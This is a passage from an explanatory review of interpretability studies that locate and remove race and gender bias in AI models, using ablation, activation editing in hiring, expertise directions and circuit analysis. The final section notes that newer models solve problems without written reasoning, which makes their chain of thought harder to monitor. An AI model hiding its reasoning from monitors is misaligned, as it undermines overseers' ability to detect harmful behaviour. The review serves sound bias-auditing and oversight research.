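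Zhao and colleagues encountered this problem in models that answer questions about photographs. They distinguish controlled effects, which occur when researchers force a replacement, from natural effects, which occur without one. They report that the natural indirect effect was close to zero even though forced replacements changed the answers, and conclude that a model can represent gender without using it. But the paper is inconsistent, because its main results for one model list natural effects almost equal to the controlled ones.

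Their measure of gender bias has a more basic flaw. They asked, for example, whether there was a female doctor in a photograph, then repeated the question about the same photograph with "male" in place of "female". The first question always used the person's actual gender, so a model that answered both correctly would change from yes to no and show a very large effect of gender. The experiment can locate where information about gender influences an answer, but that influence may be accurate perception instead of bias.

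### Removing race and gender from a decision

An ablation that removes an existing disparity is better evidence that a model was using a feature. Ahsan and Wallace first tried ablation on a simple task. They asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. They compared telling the models to avoid stereotypes with setting the feature for Black identity to zero.

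| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change | With instruction | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The feature clearly contributed to the stereotypes in these invented patients. The researchers then gave the models more realistic tasks. The models either read notes about a patient and judged whether there was evidence of one of these conditions, or read a case description and judged whether the patient should receive pain medication. Each case appeared once with a Black patient and once with a White one.

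Race made a statistically significant difference in all five tests, though not always in the same direction. The smaller model favoured Black patients for pain medication, while the larger one favoured White patients. Ahsan and Wallace measured the difference in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In four tests the difference was between 0.15 and 0.20, which could change the chance of "yes" relative to "no" by at most about 5 percentage points. For uterine fibroids it was 0.51, which could change that chance by at most about 13 points.

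This time, removing race features barely helped. The researchers set seven features to zero in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The gap stayed the same in three tests and fell by only 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. Zeroing the features in five layers instead of one worked no better. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests, but overcorrected in the test about cocaine.

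Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more dispersed and more entangled with medical concepts in realistic notes than in invented patients. If so, deleting every feature that carries racial information would also delete information that doctors need. The auditor would still have to decide when a medical concept is standing in for race.

Karvonen and Marks had much more success with hiring decisions. After realistic prompts had produced racial and gender gaps in four open models, they edited the models' activations in four steps:

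1. They ran each model on invented applications that signalled different races or genders, and calculated the average activations for each group at every layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each number by its usual variation, and scaled the result to a length of one. This gave a direction u for race and another for gender.
3. They measured how far each group's average lay along u, and took the midpoint, b.
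4. As the model read a real résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along both directions, at every word and every layer.

For a single direction, the last step replaces the activations v with

v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose activations along the direction average 6 for White applicants and 2 for Black applicants, so the midpoint is 4. If an applicant's value is 5.5, the edit subtracts 1.5. Every applicant ends up at 4, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell the groups apart.

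The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only sign of race was the name of a college, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from other signals in invented applications. In settings where the models had not been biased, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. An earlier version that set the directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. MMLU doesn't test hiring, so these scores can't show whether the edited models still chose the best candidates.

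These results are good evidence that the models used race and gender in their decisions, since the edit moved activations towards ordinary values and the gaps almost disappeared. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to edits along random directions, which could show how much any disturbance of this size reduces a gap. The directions may also include differences between the invented applications besides race and gender.

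Several differences could explain why this edit worked better than Ahsan and Wallace's. Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from the groups themselves and edited every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace used features that an autoencoder happened to find and edited at most five layers. The tasks also differed, and race may be easier to separate from an IT worker's qualifications than from a patient's medical history. Karvonen and Marks also cite a study by Nguyen and Tan in which a related method removed about half of the racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when prompts were worded differently.

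Like a paired test, the edit deals only with how a model responds to signals of race, so a gap caused by applicants' postcodes could remain.

### Internal differences that do not reach the output

Some models show differences between groups in their activations but not in their decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents a user's expertise. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences from beginners. The difference gives the direction, and a user's expertise score is how far the activations lie along it.

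The researchers asked three open models 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, adding a sentence in which the user stated a race, gender or income level. They collected five answers to each question for each group. They measured behaviour by the reading level of the answers, expecting a model to write more complex text for an expert. Steering along the expertise direction did raise the reading level.

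Users who said they worked in the relevant occupation got higher expertise scores, as they should. But the scores also varied with race and gender when nothing else changed. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, but it did vary with income, so bias related to social class was visible in the models' behaviour.

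Fuentes and Mueller then used the 111 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between racial or gender groups, but steering changed the rates considerably.

| Model | Hired when steered towards expertise | Hired without steering | Hired when steered away from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
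| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The candidates Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, even though steering it away from expertise made it reject more people. Fuentes and Mueller explain that the model relies more on other qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork. Without steering, its decisions therefore seem to depend on something other than the expertise direction, so a difference between groups along that direction may not affect anyone.

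The researchers call a model biased if it has mechanisms in which irrelevant attributes "inform its internal reasoning about a person's capabilities". By that definition, an internal difference counts as bias even if every applicant gets the same decision. But it isn't discrimination in the usual sense of worse treatment, just as an employer who privately holds a stereotype but hires fairly has not discriminated against anyone. A difference in activations is also less informative than a stereotype, because the expertise score is a position along a direction, and the words "low income" might shift it for reasons unrelated to competence.

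An internal difference can still be a useful warning. Fuentes and Mueller point out that unusual prompts or further training can bring out behaviour that developers thought they had removed, and Karvonen and Marks's models appeared fair until the prompts became more realistic. The behavioural tests could also have missed a real difference, because reading level is a crude measure of how well a model treats someone, and Llama-3-8B hired so many candidates that few could have been close to the cutoff. But Fuentes and Mueller didn't test whether models with larger internal differences go on to discriminate more, and an auditor would need that evidence before rejecting a model because of an internal difference.

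### Whether the findings are stable and specific

A finding about a model's internal workings is most useful if it still holds for other inputs and after further training, and if changing the relevant feature affects the bias and little else. Several studies from 2026 suggest that it is hard to achieve all of this at once.

Findings often don't transfer between models. Hu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to infer patients' race from notes that only hinted at it. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen's most common mistake was the same, but it occurred only 27 times, while Mistral most often misclassified White patients as Black. The neurons associated with race also differed. One in Llama was linked to Chinese surnames, and one in Qwen to the words "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation".

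The most active neurons were not always the most influential. Llama's neurons for indirect signs of Asian identity were consistently active, but changing them corrected fewer mistakes than changing the neurons for explicit racial terms. Hu and colleagues changed the neurons by multiplying positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, which made all of them strongly negative. Doing this to the neurons for explicit terms corrected the answers for all of Qwen's misclassified patients, 75% of Mistral's and about 80% of Llama's. With a factor of 20 instead of 5, Qwen failed to give a recognisable answer 63% of the time.

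The researchers tested these corrections on patients the models had misclassified, mostly White patients labelled as Asian. Suppressing the answer "Asian" will correct many of those mistakes, but it might also make the models misclassify patients who are Asian. A model that misclassifies patients by race also doesn't necessarily treat anyone worse.

Further training can change which parts of a network are associated with a bias. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency of language models to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to this tendency in four models, then compared the 300 most important connections before and after further training on Shakespeare, which was unrelated to the test sentences. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of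 its most important connections for positive statements about "us", but Llama-2 7B kept only 2%. Anyone who had mapped the bias in Llama-2 before this training would have had to start again.

Prama and colleagues also tested whether the connections they identified mattered more than others. They replaced the signals in the top 1% of connections with those from altered sentences, and compared this with replacing the signals in the same number of randomly chosen connections.

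| Model | Reduction in bias, selected connections | Reduction in bias, random connections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The selected connections clearly mattered more, but replacing them also made the models much worse at general language tasks, so some of the reduction in bias may have come from damaging the models. The bias was also less concentrated than the researchers suggest. When they kept only the 30 most important connections, the score on their main measure of bias differed from the full network's by at least 60% in every model.

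*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* tested whether locating a gender effect helps to reduce it. Zhao and colleagues weakened six layers of one model, one at a time. Weakening the layer with the second-largest indirect effect barely changed their bias score, while weakening some layers with smaller effects changed it a lot. The correlation between indirect effect and change in bias score was 0.33, which is close to meaningless with only six layers. The researchers acknowledge that weakening the layers that process images may have impaired the model's image processing instead of reducing its bias. In another model, different layers mattered most when the question no longer mentioned an occupation.

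*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows the general problem most clearly, although none of its six tasks concerns bias. A circuit is a set of parts in a model that together produce a behaviour. The researchers looked for circuits in five language models for tasks such as addition and answering science questions. They measured how many parts recurred from one example to the next, and whether removing a task's circuit harmed performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit did.

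When the parts were large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, the circuits were consistent but not specific. A typical example shared 89% of its circuit with the circuit for the task as a whole. But with the main method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. When the parts were individual neurons, the difference was 29 points, but a typical example shared only 4% of its circuit with the rest of the task. Features from sparse autoencoders, which the researchers tested in one model, gave similar results to neurons.

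If the same is true of discrimination, the same large components might be involved in decisions about thousands of applicants but also be needed for most of the model's other tasks, so removing them would damage its other abilities. Individual neurons might explain why the model rejected one applicant but tell an auditor almost nothing about the next. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods that edit directions in the activations, which may be why Karvonen and Marks could change hiring decisions without much harm to other abilities.

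The choice of method also affects the result. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits for the same tasks. For large components, the two circuits for a given task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that a single method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Two auditors using different methods could therefore blame different components of the same model, even if neither made a mistake.

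### What companies can use these tools for now

The companies that build large commercial models have the best access to the models' activations, and they have new reasons to examine them. Lindsey argues that models' written reasoning may become less useful for finding problems as models do more of their work without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, searching a hiring model's written reasoning for mentions of race will become an even weaker test for discrimination.

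Anthropic's interpretability team now uses models' activations to investigate unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and to find which parts of the context led to it. Lindsey says the concern about written reasoning also makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

The same kind of monitor could help find unverbalized bias. It might show that a model represented an applicant as an immigrant while assessing a loan, even if its reasoning mentioned only debts and income. The lender would then know which paired test to run to check whether the applicant's background changed the decision. But a lender that uses Claude over the internet can't read its activations, so it would have to rely on Anthropic to look for the bias and report it.
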